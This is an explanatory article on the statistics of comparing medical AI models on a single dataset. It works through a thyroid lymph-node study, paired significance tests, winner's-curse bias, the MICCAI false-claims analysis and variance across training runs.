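# Whether comparisons of medical AI models on a single dataset support claims of clinical superiority

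## What does a comparison on one dataset measure?

In a single-dataset comparison, researchers train several models on one collection of patient data, test them on other patients from the same collection, and compare the scores. This kind of study is common in medical AI. Typically, a team trains some well-known kinds of neural network and a new model of its own on a few hundred or a few thousand scans, and finds that the new model scores best. More than 80% of medical imaging papers that introduce a new method claim that it outperforms the others, according to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025). Some teams also call the best-scoring model clinically superior. In medicine, that means patients fare better, or receive better care, than under current practice, which is what clinical trials test.

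### The kinds of model

A neural network turns an input, such as a scan, into an output, such as a probability of cancer, through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, start out random. During training, a program feeds the network labelled examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. The final, fixed set of weights is a trained model. The procedure that produces it, called a training method, gives a different trained model on each run because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the random seed determines both.

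A convolutional network takes in a grid of values, usually the pixels of an image. It slides small filters across the grid, each of which responds to one local pattern, and passes the results to further layers that detect larger patterns. *Essential Concepts in Artificial Intelligence* (Mendoza Bolivar and Satzer, 2025), a primer for pediatricians, gives the example of a chest X-ray, in which the early layers might detect lines at various angles, the middle layers larger shapes, and the late layers tissues or an enlarged heart.

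Recurrent networks process a sequence, such as a recording of breath sounds or a series of blood pressure readings, one step at a time and carry forward a running summary of the earlier steps. The most familiar kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has extra machinery for keeping older information. Even so, recurrent networks tend to give recent events more weight than distant ones. *Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment*, a review of models that predict illness from patient records, describes this weakness.

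Attention removes that limitation by computing, for each element of the input, how much every other element matters to it, however far apart they are. In a medical record, a diagnosis from ten years ago can therefore count for as much as last week's blood test. Today's chatbots use the transformer, a design built around attention, and researchers now apply transformers to images and video as well as text.

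A unimodal model takes one kind of input, and a multimodal model takes more than one. *Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Lung Disease Detection* (Estay Zamorano, Dehghan Firoozabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a multimodal system called PneumoFusion-Net, which combines CT images, clinical text, laboratory values and radiology reports to tell bacterial from viral pneumonia. Designers of multimodal models must choose when to combine the inputs. In early fusion, they join the raw inputs before the network extracts any features. In late fusion, they train a separate model on each input and combine the predictions, so the training data for the different inputs need not come from the same patients. In the scoping review *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (2024), most designs join the inputs between these two stages, with late fusion accounting for 14% of cases and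 early fusion for 6%.

### Dividing the patients

Researchers usually split a dataset into a training part, from which the model learns its weights, a validation part, on which they choose settings such as the learning rate, and a test part, which they don't use until the end. They need the test part because a model can memorise quirks of the patients it learned from, which can make its score on those patients badly misleading. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, drew samples of various sizes from a trial of 20,207 injured patients, fitted a model to each sample to predict death within 28 days, and scored each model on the same patients it had learned from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model fitted to all the patients scored 0.815, while the models fitted to small samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under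 1.

When a dataset has few patients, a fixed test set wastes data, so many teams use k-fold cross-validation instead. They split the dataset into, say, ten equal folds, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. Every patient then gets a prediction from a model that was not trained on that patient's data. However, the final score comes from ten trained models rather than one.

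Machine learning engineers use "validation" for the part of the data used to choose a model's settings, while medical statisticians use it for testing the model. Internal validation means testing on patients from the source of the training data, and external validation means testing on patients from another source, such as a different hospital. Cross-validation and random splits are internal. Papers often call a randomly chosen test set "independent", but Collins and colleagues reject the label because the training and test data come from the same source.

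### Reading the scores

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain the usual metrics using one model, ADNEX, which estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 with a malignant tumour and 460 with a benign one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The 894 women form 199,640 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, and ADNEX gave the higher probability to the woman with cancer in 91% of them, so its AUROC is 0.91. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear to have a risk of about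 1%.

Checking calibration reveals that kind of error. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. ADNEX ranked patients well, but its probabilities were somewhat too low, and 23% more women had cancer than it predicted.

To act on a probability, a doctor needs a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which a patient counts as positive. For ADNEX, experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for choosing more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from medical reasoning about harms, and they object to choosing it to optimize a statistic.

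Accuracy is the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly at a given threshold. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 malignant tumours and cleared 296 benign ones, so its accuracy was 0.79. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. It can also be high for a useless model when the disease is rare. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a model that classifies everybody as healthy is 99% accurate.

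Net benefit does count the harms. It subtracts the false positives, weighted by the harm of a false alarm, from the true positives and divides the result by the number of patients. At a 10% threshold, each false positive weighs one ninth as much as a true positive, so ADNEX, with 414 true and 164 false positives, has a net benefit of 0.44. Extensive surgery on all 894 women would give 0.43. Although ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, its improvement over operating on everyone was rather small at that threshold, and Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUROC value is enough to call a model useful.

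The Dice score is used for a different task, outlining a structure on an image. It is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so identical outlines score 1 and outlines that do not overlap score 0.

### Nine models for thyroid surgery

*Dual-Tracer Imaging and Deep Learning for Real-Time Prediction of Lymph Node Metastasis* (Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the design, and more careful than many. Papillary thyroid cancer often spreads to lymph nodes in the neck, and according to the paper, 30% to 80% of patients whose scans look clear may have hidden spread. Removing too many nodes risks damaging the nerve to the voice box and the glands that regulate calcium, while removing too few may leave cancer behind. Surgeons can use the sentinel node, the first to receive lymph from the tumour, as a guide.

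The researchers injected two tracers around each tumour, a fluorescent dye and a suspension of carbon particles, and filmed the lymph as it drained. They kept three minutes, or 150 frames, of each film. Two experienced surgeons outlined the nodes by hand, and their outlines agreed with a Dice score of 0.91 on a sample of frames that both had marked. All nine networks were multimodal, combining features from the film with clinical data, including whether the sentinel node contained cancer. One task was to predict cancer in second-echelon nodes, which receive lymph from the sentinel node, and the other was to predict it in any node except the sentinel one.

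All the patients came from one hospital in Chongqing, which enrolled 301 people between April and October 2024. After exclusions, some for unclear films, 131 remained. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 335, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Deep Learning-Based Intraoperative Dual-tracer Video Analysis of Sentinel Lymph Node Mapping*, a copy of the study's registry entry. Of the 131, 37 had cancer in second-echelon nodes and 47 in at least one non-sentinel node.

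Zhou and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation and kept all 150 frames from a patient in the same fold, which prevents a model from recognising a patient it has already seen. There was no separate test set. The "testing set" in their tables consists of the pooled predictions for the left-out patients, about 13 per fold. Each network therefore went through ten training runs per task, one for each fold, and the paper mentions neither random seeds nor any repetition of the whole procedure. These are the test AUROCs, with 95% confidence intervals for the networks:

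| Model | Second-echelon nodes | Any non-sentinel node |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM + Transformer | 0.982 (0.959–1.000) | 0.983 (0.964–0.996) |
| Transformer | 0.981 (0.957–0.997) | 0.945 (0.906–0.977) |
| CNN + LSTM | 0.943 (0.896–0.979) | 0.943 (0.888–0.984) |
| Crossformer (a transformer variant) | 0.906 (0.840–0.961) | 0.811 (0.725–0.889) |
| LSTM + Crossformer | 0.899 (0.827–0.957) | 0.856 (0.788–0.919) |
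| CNN + LSTM + Attention | 0.898 (0.829–0.954) | 0.765 (0.676–0.844) |
| CNN (convolutional network) | 0.878 (0.812–0.935) | 0.738 (0.645–0.822) |
| 3D-CNN | 0.851 (0.777–0.914) | 0.804 (0.723–0.880) |
| LSTM | 0.829 (0.744–0.907) | 0.903 (0.845–0.950) |
| Logistic regression, clinical data only | 0.816 | 0.746 |

The hybrid of LSTM and Transformer scored highest in both columns. For second-echelon nodes its lead over the plain Transformer was 0.001, equivalent to a few of the 3,478 possible pairs of patients. The hybrid classified 124 of the 131 patients correctly and the Transformer 123. The hybrid found 35 of the 37 patients with spread and raised five false alarms, while the Transformer found 32 and raised three. The Transformer therefore had better specificity and positive predictive value (the share of its alarms that were correct) on this task, although Zhou and colleagues write that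 the hybrid consistently outperformed the other eight networks on their twelve metrics. The twelve metrics also overlap. The Dice and F1 columns are identical because the two formulas are equivalent for yes-or-no predictions.

The hybrid's lead was wider for non-sentinel nodes, 0.983 against 0.945. But when the researchers compared the models in pairs and corrected for the number of comparisons, the hybrid was significantly better than two of the eight other models for second-echelon nodes and none of them for non-sentinel nodes.

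The phrase "superior potential clinical utility" comes from a plot of net benefit, in which the hybrid scored higher than the other networks over most of the thresholds that the researchers considered clinically relevant. In their discussion, however, they call the decision-support potential exploratory, advise caution about the high AUROCs because internal validation cannot rule out optimism, and want tests at several centres before anyone claims that the model generalises. They also note that median follow-up was 12 months and that some patients never had the nodes at the side of the neck removed, so spread there may have been missed.

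### Five claims

A sentence like "our model is superior" can mean at least five things:

1. This trained model scored higher on these test cases.
2. It would score higher on new patients from the same source.
3. Its training method is better for this task.
4. It is better at other hospitals.
5. Using it improves care.

The thyroid table directly shows only claim 1, the higher score on these test cases, and the other claims are inferences. Even claim 1 needs a small adjustment, because the 0.982 comes from ten sets of weights, each tested on a tenth of the patients.

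Claim 2 concerns the next patients at the same hospital in Chongqing. Cross-validation is a reasonable way to estimate how a model would perform on them, but the estimate rests on 37 patients with second-echelon spread. It also applies only to patients like the 131 whom the researchers kept, and a surgeon will not always have a clear film. The researchers also picked the winner by the same scores they then reported for it. The top model of nine has probably had some luck, so its score is likely to be lower on new patients.

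Zhou and colleagues compare the hybrid with "alternative architectures" and attribute its lead to the signal, which changes over time and varies across the node. They are therefore making claim 3, about the training method. That claim needs evidence that the hybrid would still win if they retrained every network with other seeds, and that the other networks were tuned as well as the hybrid. They gave all nine networks the same hand-picked settings, but settings that suit one architecture may work poorly for another.

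For claim 4, superiority at other hospitals, the study has no data, and its authors admit as much.

Claim 5, better care, appears in the paper's plain-language summary, where the tool "will help doctors" plan surgery, avoid unnecessary treatment and lower the chance of recurrence. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the surgeons followed their standard protocol and the model's predictions did not influence treatment. The table also makes the wrong comparison for this claim, because a hospital without the hybrid would examine the sentinel node under a microscope, not use a Crossformer. In Chongqing, a sentinel node with cancer already led to wider surgery.

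Comparing the networks with a simple clinical rule matters more, and the paper's counts allow a rough version of that comparison. A surgeon who assumed second-echelon spread whenever the sentinel node contained cancer would have caught 34 of the 37 patients with spread and raised 24 false alarms, for an accuracy of 0.79. Four of the nine networks were less accurate. The hybrid caught one more patient than the rule and raised only five false alarms, so if its performance held up, the likely gain would be fewer unnecessary dissections. This result is more interesting than the hybrid's lead over the plain Transformer, and the AUROC table does not show it.

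The five claims do not always build on one another. A hospital that installs one fixed set of weights does not need claim 3, that the training method would win again on average, whereas a researcher choosing an architecture for the next project mainly needs that claim.

### What the design is good for

The main advantage of a single-dataset comparison is that every model is tested on the same patients with the same labels. Scores from different studies mix differences between models with differences between patients. Zhou and colleagues mention two earlier thyroid studies, with AUROCs of 0.709 and 0.831, and rightly decline to say that 0.982 beats them, since those studies had other patients, other inputs and, in one case, a narrower question. The Chongqing table avoids this problem because all nine networks classified the same 131 people.

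The design is also cheap. Zhou and colleagues trained all their models on a server with one graphics card, using films that the hospital had collected over seven months. A multicentre study would have needed agreements, matching cameras and surgeons trained in the same injection technique. That expense would be hard to justify for a model that could not beat logistic regression on the hospital's own data. Collins and colleagues, statisticians who are strict about validation, also regard internal validation as the minimum for any new model and consider it inefficient to hold back data for external validation while a model is still under development.

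A comparison on one dataset can work as a first filter. In the thyroid study, the LSTM scored 0.829 for second-echelon nodes, barely above the 0.816 of a regression that did not use the films, and a team short of time could reasonably drop it for that task. But on the other task, with the same patients and films, the LSTM came fourth of nine with 0.903, well ahead of the regression's 0.746. With so few patients, a filter will sometimes reject a good model, so a team using one is better off discarding only the models that trail by a wide margin and carrying several of the rest forward.

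## Could the gap be chance in the choice of test patients?

A model's score depends partly on which patients are in the test set. If the hospital in Chongqing had enrolled its thyroid patients six months later, it would have filmed 131 different people, and each of the nine networks would have scored somewhat higher or lower. A model's higher score on these test cases (claim 1) supports the claim that it would score higher on new patients from the same source (claim 2) only if its lead is large compared with this variation.

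### The standard error of a score

Suppose model A classifies 455 of 500 test patients correctly, an accuracy of 0.91. The standard error describes how much that figure would typically vary across other random groups of 500 patients from the same source. For an accuracy p on n patients it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.013 here. About 95% of the time, a score lands within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.885 to 0.935. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many patients.

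In segmentation, each patient has a separate Dice score, and the standard error of the average is the standard deviation across patients divided by √n. Papers often report the standard deviation, which is easy to mistake for the standard error. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a larger test set reduces the uncertainty about the average, but does not shrink the standard deviation and only gives a more precise estimate of it.

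André and colleagues tested common methods of computing confidence intervals on 24 medical image classification and segmentation tasks, with 19 trained models for each kind of task. An interval 0.1 wide required about 250 cases for classification and 50 for segmentation. A reliable interval required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and how it was averaged.

### Two models on the same patients

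Now suppose that model B classifies 450 of the same 500 patients correctly, an accuracy of 0.90. Its confidence interval overlaps heavily with model A's, but the overlap does not settle the matter, because the two models share much of their luck. If the test set happens to contain many blurred scans, both scores suffer. A paired comparison removes that shared luck by looking at the two models patient by patient:

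| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 428 | 27 |
| **A wrong** | 22 | 23 |

The 428 patients whom both models classified correctly and the 23 whom both got wrong don't help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the 49 remaining patients, on whom they disagreed, would be like a coin toss, and one side's lead after 49 tosses has a standard deviation of √49, or 7. Model A's lead is 27 − 22 = 5, so z, the lead divided by its standard deviation, is about 0.71.

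Turning z into a probability that model A is really better requires a prior, an assumption about how plausible each possible gap was before the test. Under a flat prior, which treats all gaps as equally plausible, the chance that B is actually at least as good as A is about 0.24. If the researchers had tested the models on two separate groups of 500 patients and found the same accuracies, the chance would have been about 0.29, so pairing helps only slightly here.

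If the models kept disagreeing on 9.8% of patients and the gap stayed at 0.01, it would take about 2,650 patients to reduce the chance of a reversed order to 0.05. A team planning such a study would need more, because the observed gap is smaller than the true one about half the time. For an 80% chance of meeting the 0.05 threshold, the team would need roughly 6,000 patients.

McNemar's test is the standard test for a table of disagreements. Its usual form subtracts one from the lead as a correction for small counts, squares the result and divides by the number of disagreements. For A and B that gives 16/49, or 0.33, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. *Automated detection of polymicrogyria in pediatric patients using deep learning* compares a model trained on enhanced brain scans with one trained on ordinary scans, to detect a malformation in which the brain's surface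 has too many small folds. These models also disagreed on 49 cases, but the one trained on enhanced scans was right on 44 of them and the other on only 5. The statistic is 38²/49, or 29.47, so chance in the choice of cases is a very poor explanation for the difference.

The published counts for the thyroid networks allow a rough calculation of the same kind. For second-echelon nodes, the hybrid of LSTM and Transformer found three more patients with spread than the plain Transformer and raised two more false alarms, so the two networks must have classified at least five patients differently. If they differed on only those five, the three-to-two split leaves a probability of about 0.34 that the plain Transformer is at least as accurate. Any further differences would push that probability closer to one half.

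McNemar's test compares right-or-wrong answers, so comparing AUROCs requires a different test, such as DeLong's. For each patient with the disease, DeLong's test computes the share of healthy patients whom the model ranked lower, and for each healthy patient, the share of diseased patients whom the model ranked higher. The average of either set of shares is the AUROC, and the spread within both sets gives its standard error. When two models rank the same patients, the test also measures how much their shares vary together, to account for the pairing. The precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, so a test set of 5,000 people is effectively small if only 40 of them have the disease.

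*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) applied paired DeLong tests to networks that detect pneumonia on children's chest X-rays. The test set had about 620 images, more than many papers use, but the tests still could not distinguish most of the networks pretrained on images other than X-rays from one another.

The paired bootstrap works for almost any score. From a test set of n patients, a program draws n patients at random with replacement, so some come up more than once and others not at all. It scores both models on the same draw, records the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval for the gap. If the interval includes zero, chance remains a plausible explanation.

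*MEMOIR-VLM* used this procedure to test whether brain scans improve a multimodal model's diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease over clinical data alone. The researchers drew 10,000 resamples of their 474 test subjects, kept the number of people with each diagnosis fixed, and scored both versions of the model on each resample. They also ran McNemar's exact test, which computes the coin-toss probabilities directly and suits small counts.

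### What counts as one case

All three methods, in their ordinary form, assume that test cases are independent, but medical images often are not. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, which compares networks for grading diabetic eye disease, uses one test collection of 1,744 images from 874 people. Both eyes of the same person tend to look alike, so the second adds less information than a new person's eye would. For that collection, the researchers ran a bootstrap that resampled people, keeping each person's images together, because resampling single images would have understated the uncertainty.

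The test cases in the polymicrogyria result may not be independent. A net gain of 39 cases raised accuracy by 2.16 points, which implies about 1,800 test cases. That is a lot of children for one brain malformation, so the cases are probably scan slices, several per child. McNemar's test would then overstate the evidence, although a split of 44 to 5 might well remain significant after correcting for this.

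The problem gets worse when a few cases dominate the score. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) rebuilt a published method that finds blur, folds, air bubbles and pen marks on microscope slides. The benchmark has 24 test slides and many millions of pixels, but four of the slides contain 70% of the marked pixels. The test set therefore provides only about as much information as six equally weighted slides. The confidence interval for a single F1 score, which equals the Dice score for yes-or-no predictions, spans nearly 0.4.

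One of the comparisons holds up under a paired test. An extra training term raised the F1 score from 0.673 to 0.688, a tiny change next to an interval of that width. But both versions were tested on the same slides, and the paired test gave a p-value of 0.031, meaning that a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time if the term did nothing. The improvement also appeared when Moutselos and Maglogiannis retrained the models. The difference between the new method and a conventional supervised detector, the comparison readers would care about most, could not be distinguished from chance.

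### When a test finds no difference

A test set can also be too small to reveal a real difference between models. *Automatic Segmentation of Ischaemic Stroke Lesions Using Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* compares three models on 15 patients. The researchers used paired tests on each of four metrics. The smallest p-value was 0.094, and every bootstrap interval for the average difference included zero. These results do not show that the models are equally good, because scores varied across patients by about as much as the average score, and with only 15 patients the tests would probably miss a clinically important difference.

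Showing that two models perform about equally well requires an equivalence test. Researchers first choose a margin within which a difference would not matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the first model is worse by more than the margin and the other to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the gap has to fit inside the margin. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Asare, Sagoe and Kissi, 2026) used a margin of three percentage points to compare a convolutional network, ResNet50, with a transformer, ViT-B/16, on 4,000 images from endoscopies, in which doctors pass a camera into the digestive tract.

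In cross-validation, ResNet50 reached 92.12% and ViT-B/16 reached 91.70%, a gap of 0.43 points with a 90% interval from −0.33 to +1.18. The two models are equivalent under the margin used, but a team that regards one point of accuracy as an advance could not call them equivalent, because the interval extends past one point. Asare and colleagues kept near-duplicate images in the same fold but had no patient-level validation, so the interval is too narrow if many images come from the same people.

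### Reporting the best of several models

So far the comparison has involved two models chosen in advance. A typical paper tests five or ten and reports the highest score, which favours whichever model happened to do best on the patients in the test set. Suppose five models all have a true accuracy of 0.90, and a team tests them on 500 patients. Each score has a standard error of 0.0134. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the five scores lies on average 1.16 standard errors above the truth, so the best model appears to have an accuracy of about 0.916. On new patients, its accuracy would average 0.90.

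Real models tend to fail on the same hard cases, so the luck they share in the choice of test patients raises or lowers all their scores together and doesn't create gaps between them. If the five models' errors overlap as much as those of A and B above, the best score averages about 0.912. Smaller test sets make the bias larger. If nine equally good models with an accuracy of 0.90 were tested on 131 patients, as in the thyroid study, the best score would be up to 0.04 too high.

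Chance also creates a gap between the best-scoring model and the second. Among the five equally good models, this gap averages 0.009 if their errors are independent and about 0.007 if their errors overlap as much as those of A and B. A lead of 0.01 on 500 patients is therefore roughly what five equally good models would produce.

The cleanest remedy is to pick the winner on the validation data and then test it once on patients who were not used to choose it. That only works if nobody has used the test data to tune the models. A team that wants to compare many models on the same test set can correct for the number of comparisons. Five models form ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The Holm correction, a common choice, sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next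 with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one exceeds its limit. In the Alzheimer's study, the researchers left the one comparison they had named in advance uncorrected and applied Holm to the other four.

### The 347 conference papers

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Evangelia Christodoulou, Annika Reinke and colleagues examined how often published claims hold up under this kind of scrutiny. They reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading annual conference on medical image computing. Researchers working in pairs extracted the data independently and took disagreements to two colleagues.

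The median test set held 500 images in classification papers and 62 in segmentation papers. The median gap between the best and second-best methods was 0.01, in accuracy for classification and in Dice score for segmentation. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test. More than half of all the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Only five, all on segmentation, reported a standard deviation from an independent test set.

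For papers that reported enough information, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the runner-up was truly at least as good as the winner, which they call the probability of a false claim. They used the same calculation as the worked example. Papers report each model's accuracy but hardly ever the table of disagreements, so the researchers had to assume a value for model congruence, which in classification is the share of cases that both models get right. If A is right on 91% of cases and both are right on 85.6%, then A alone is right on 5.4%. Subtracting 85.6% from B's accuracy gives the share that B alone gets right.

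To find a plausible value for congruence, they ran five network architectures on 12 other medical imaging tasks, including skin photographs, X-rays and ultrasound. The median was 0.67, with quartiles of 0.47 and 0.83. Given the implied counts of disagreements, a program then draws many possible pairs of true rates for A and B and counts how often B's is at least as high as A's. With the actual congruence of 0.856, this method also gives 0.24 for the worked example.

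In segmentation, congruence means the correlation between two models' Dice scores across patients. Christodoulou and colleagues took a median congruence of 0.67 from a competition in which 19 methods outlined ten organs. The formula divides the gap between the average scores by the standard error of the patient-by-patient differences, √((s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B)/n), where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two models' scores, r is their congruence and n is the number of patients. Higher congruence makes the standard error smaller. Most papers did not report the standard deviations, so the researchers estimated them from the average scores with a method from *Confidence intervals uncovered*, an earlier paper by Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues.

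The probability of a false claim exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. These shares cover only the 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers that had a separate test set, a second method and the necessary numbers. That excludes papers that relied on cross-validation alone, as the thyroid study did. If we treat the 43 papers as a sample of the field, the 86% has a margin of error from about 73% to 93%.

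The figure also does not mean that 86% of the claims are false. A paper with a 6% probability counts towards it, and in that paper the winner is still very likely the better model. Most of these papers lack evidence strong enough to rule out chance.

### Why eight times as many images

Christodoulou and colleagues conclude that supporting a 0.01 gain in accuracy would take a test set at least eight times larger than the median, or about 4,000 images. The worked example needed 2,650 patients. The two figures use the same 5% limit and the same gap, and differ because the rate at which the two models disagree is different. The required number of cases is about 2.7 times the rate of disagreement, divided by the square of the gap.

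*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) helps to explain the larger number. Sanchez and colleagues searched for the setting that best reproduced the published classification results and arrived at 0.737. They list it as a standard deviation, but results scored only as right or wrong cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so it is most likely the accuracy that the calculation assumed. If the runner-up is right on 73.7% of cases, the winner on 74.7%, and both are right on 67%, the models disagree on 14.4% of cases, and the required test set is about 3,900 cases.

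| Cases on which the models disagree | Cases needed to support a 0.01 gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,350 |
| 9.8% (worked example) | 2,650 |
| 14.4% (likely assumption behind the eightfold figure) | 3,900 |
| 19% (accuracies of 0.91 and 0.90, never wrong on the same case) | 5,100 |

Christodoulou and colleagues acknowledge as their main limitation that they took congruence from other data, because the papers did not report it. They repeated the analysis with the lower and upper quartiles to see how much their results depended on the assumed congruence. They did the same for the estimated standard deviations, and their conclusions for segmentation held.

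The congruence assumption can be impossible for very accurate models. Two models with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.90 must both be right on at least 81% of cases, not the assumed 67%. The procedure replaces an impossible value with the nearest possible one, here 0.81, which means assuming that the models never fail on the same patient. In the worked example, this gives 95 disagreements instead of 49 and a false-claim probability of 0.30 instead of 0.24. Weak models have the opposite problem. With accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, the procedure assumes that the winner is right wherever the runner-up is, so a lead of five cases in 500 looks almost certain to be real, with a false-claim probability below 0.02. The 86% could therefore be somewhat too high or too low, depending on the mix of papers.

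The flat prior probably understates the chance that the true order is reversed. Under it, a gap of 0.3 between two modern networks is as plausible as a gap of 0.003, but networks compared in the same table often perform similarly. If true gaps were typically about 0.01, the chance of a reversed order in the worked example would rise from 0.24 to about 0.34.

### Claims Reloaded

The same team runs Claims Reloaded, a free online tool that performs the calculation. A reviewer can enter the scores and test set size from a paper and get an estimate based on assumed congruence. Claims Reloaded's *False claims estimator* also accepts a file with one row per test case and one column per model, so researchers who have their own models' results can get a better estimate based on the actual pattern of agreement. The estimator handles only accuracy and the Dice score, so a paper that ranks its models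 by AUROC, like the thyroid study, needs DeLong's test or a bootstrap instead.

According to Claims Reloaded's *How does it work?*, a probability near zero means that the higher-scoring model is very likely better, and values under 0.05 often count as robust, depending on the context. The probability cannot exceed 0.5, because the calculation starts from the model that scored higher. A result of 0.45 is therefore almost no evidence about which model is better.

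Claims Reloaded's *Publication and Citation* page still lists the preprint as the paper to cite, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no journal version or published rebuttal. The paper has begun to influence practice. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukemia detection, cites findings of this kind as its reason for including significance tests. Sanchez and colleagues broadly reproduced the original results, with some differences at extreme values. When they also accounted for the variation from retraining the same model, the false-claim probabilities rose further.

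## Would the same model win if all were trained again?

A paired test on the same patients can show that one trained model is better than another. Claim 3, that the training method is better, needs more evidence, because a table of single runs contains only one random draw per method. If model A came from a lucky run and model B from an unlucky one, A's lead is a poor predictor of the result another team would get by training both from scratch.

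### What changes between runs

Many training programs randomize more than the starting weights and the order of the training patients. They also flip, crop or rotate the images at random (augmentation), and switch off random parts of the network at each step so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. Researchers add more randomness when they divide the patients into training, validation and test sets, and when they search for good settings such as the learning rate.

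Fixing the random seed makes the program's random draws repeatable, so a colleague can rerun the code and get the published score. That helps with checking and debugging. But ten runs with seed 42 all use the same random draws, so they don't show how much the score would change with seed 43.

Even with every random seed fixed, training the same model again can give a different result. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the parallel threads of a graphics card do not always finish in the same order. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reports 16 training runs of one image classifier with the same seeds, software and type of card. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. The paper also reports that only about a fifth of 225 conference papers that trained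 and tested networks used repeated runs.

*Multi-modal inflammatory risk modeling in post-PCI patients using behavioral and physiologic data* (Kim, 2025) illustrates the problem with a single seed. The study followed 312 patients at one South Korean hospital who wore fitness trackers after angioplasty, in which doctors widen a narrowed heart artery. Kim trained four models to predict whether a blood marker of inflammation would fall within six months. In five-fold cross-validation, the Transformer had an AUROC of 0.88, the LSTM 0.84, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) 0.81 and logistic regression 0.76.

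Kim fixed the seed at 42. The paper also mentions ten independent runs, but it reports the spread (±) only across the five folds. Elsewhere in the paper, a Transformer with the same inputs scores 0.83 on a held-out 15% of the patients. The Transformer's two scores differ by 0.05, more than the 0.04 between the Transformer and the LSTM. The held-out part contained only about 47 patients, so the choice of patients could explain much of the difference. With one seed, there is no way to tell how much came from training.

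### Which sources of chance matter most

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) published the founding analysis of this question, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which covers five tasks: two on images, two on language and one on predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness, they trained the network 200 times, varying only that source. To vary the data, they drew a new training set with replacement each time and tested on the examples left out.

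The choice of data contributed the most variance, and starting weights usually contributed less than half as much. The order of the data and the search for settings each contributed about as much as the starting weights. The researchers repeated the search 20 times with each of three methods. The spread from the choice of data was close to the standard error for a test set of that size, so most of it reflected the limited number of test cases.

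Teams usually repeat an experiment by retraining the network with new starting weights on one fixed split. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the average of any number of such runs is at best about as precise as two independent repetitions of the whole procedure, including the split and the tuning. Changing the split, weights, data order and augmentation together, while tuning only once, came closer to full repetition in most tasks. This took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 full repetitions.

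They then used the measured variation to simulate comparisons between two methods. A single-run comparison counted as a win if the gap exceeded a typical published improvement, which is about two standard deviations of a method's score. This rule produced a winner in about 10% of cases where the methods were equally good, and it missed about 75% of real improvements. A typical results table has no threshold, so one method always comes out ahead.

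Averaging 50 runs while keeping the same threshold reduced false alarms to below 5% but raised the share of missed improvements to about 90%. Many real improvements were smaller than the threshold, and after averaging, random variation no longer pushed them above it.

### The probability that A beats B

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend a different criterion, the probability that A beats B in a single run when the data split, the seeds and other sources of randomness all vary. To estimate it, a team trains A and B in pairs. Both models in a pair get the same data split and, where it makes sense, the same seeds, and these change from pair to pair. The estimate is the share of pairs in which A scores higher.

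They set the threshold at a 0.75 probability that one model beats the other, which separated real improvements from noise reasonably well in all five tasks. Keeping both false alarms and missed improvements at 5% requires 29 pairs of training runs, because (3.29 / (√6 × 0.25))² ≈ 28.9. The 3.29 is twice 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution, and 0.25 is the difference between the threshold and the 0.5 expected by chance.

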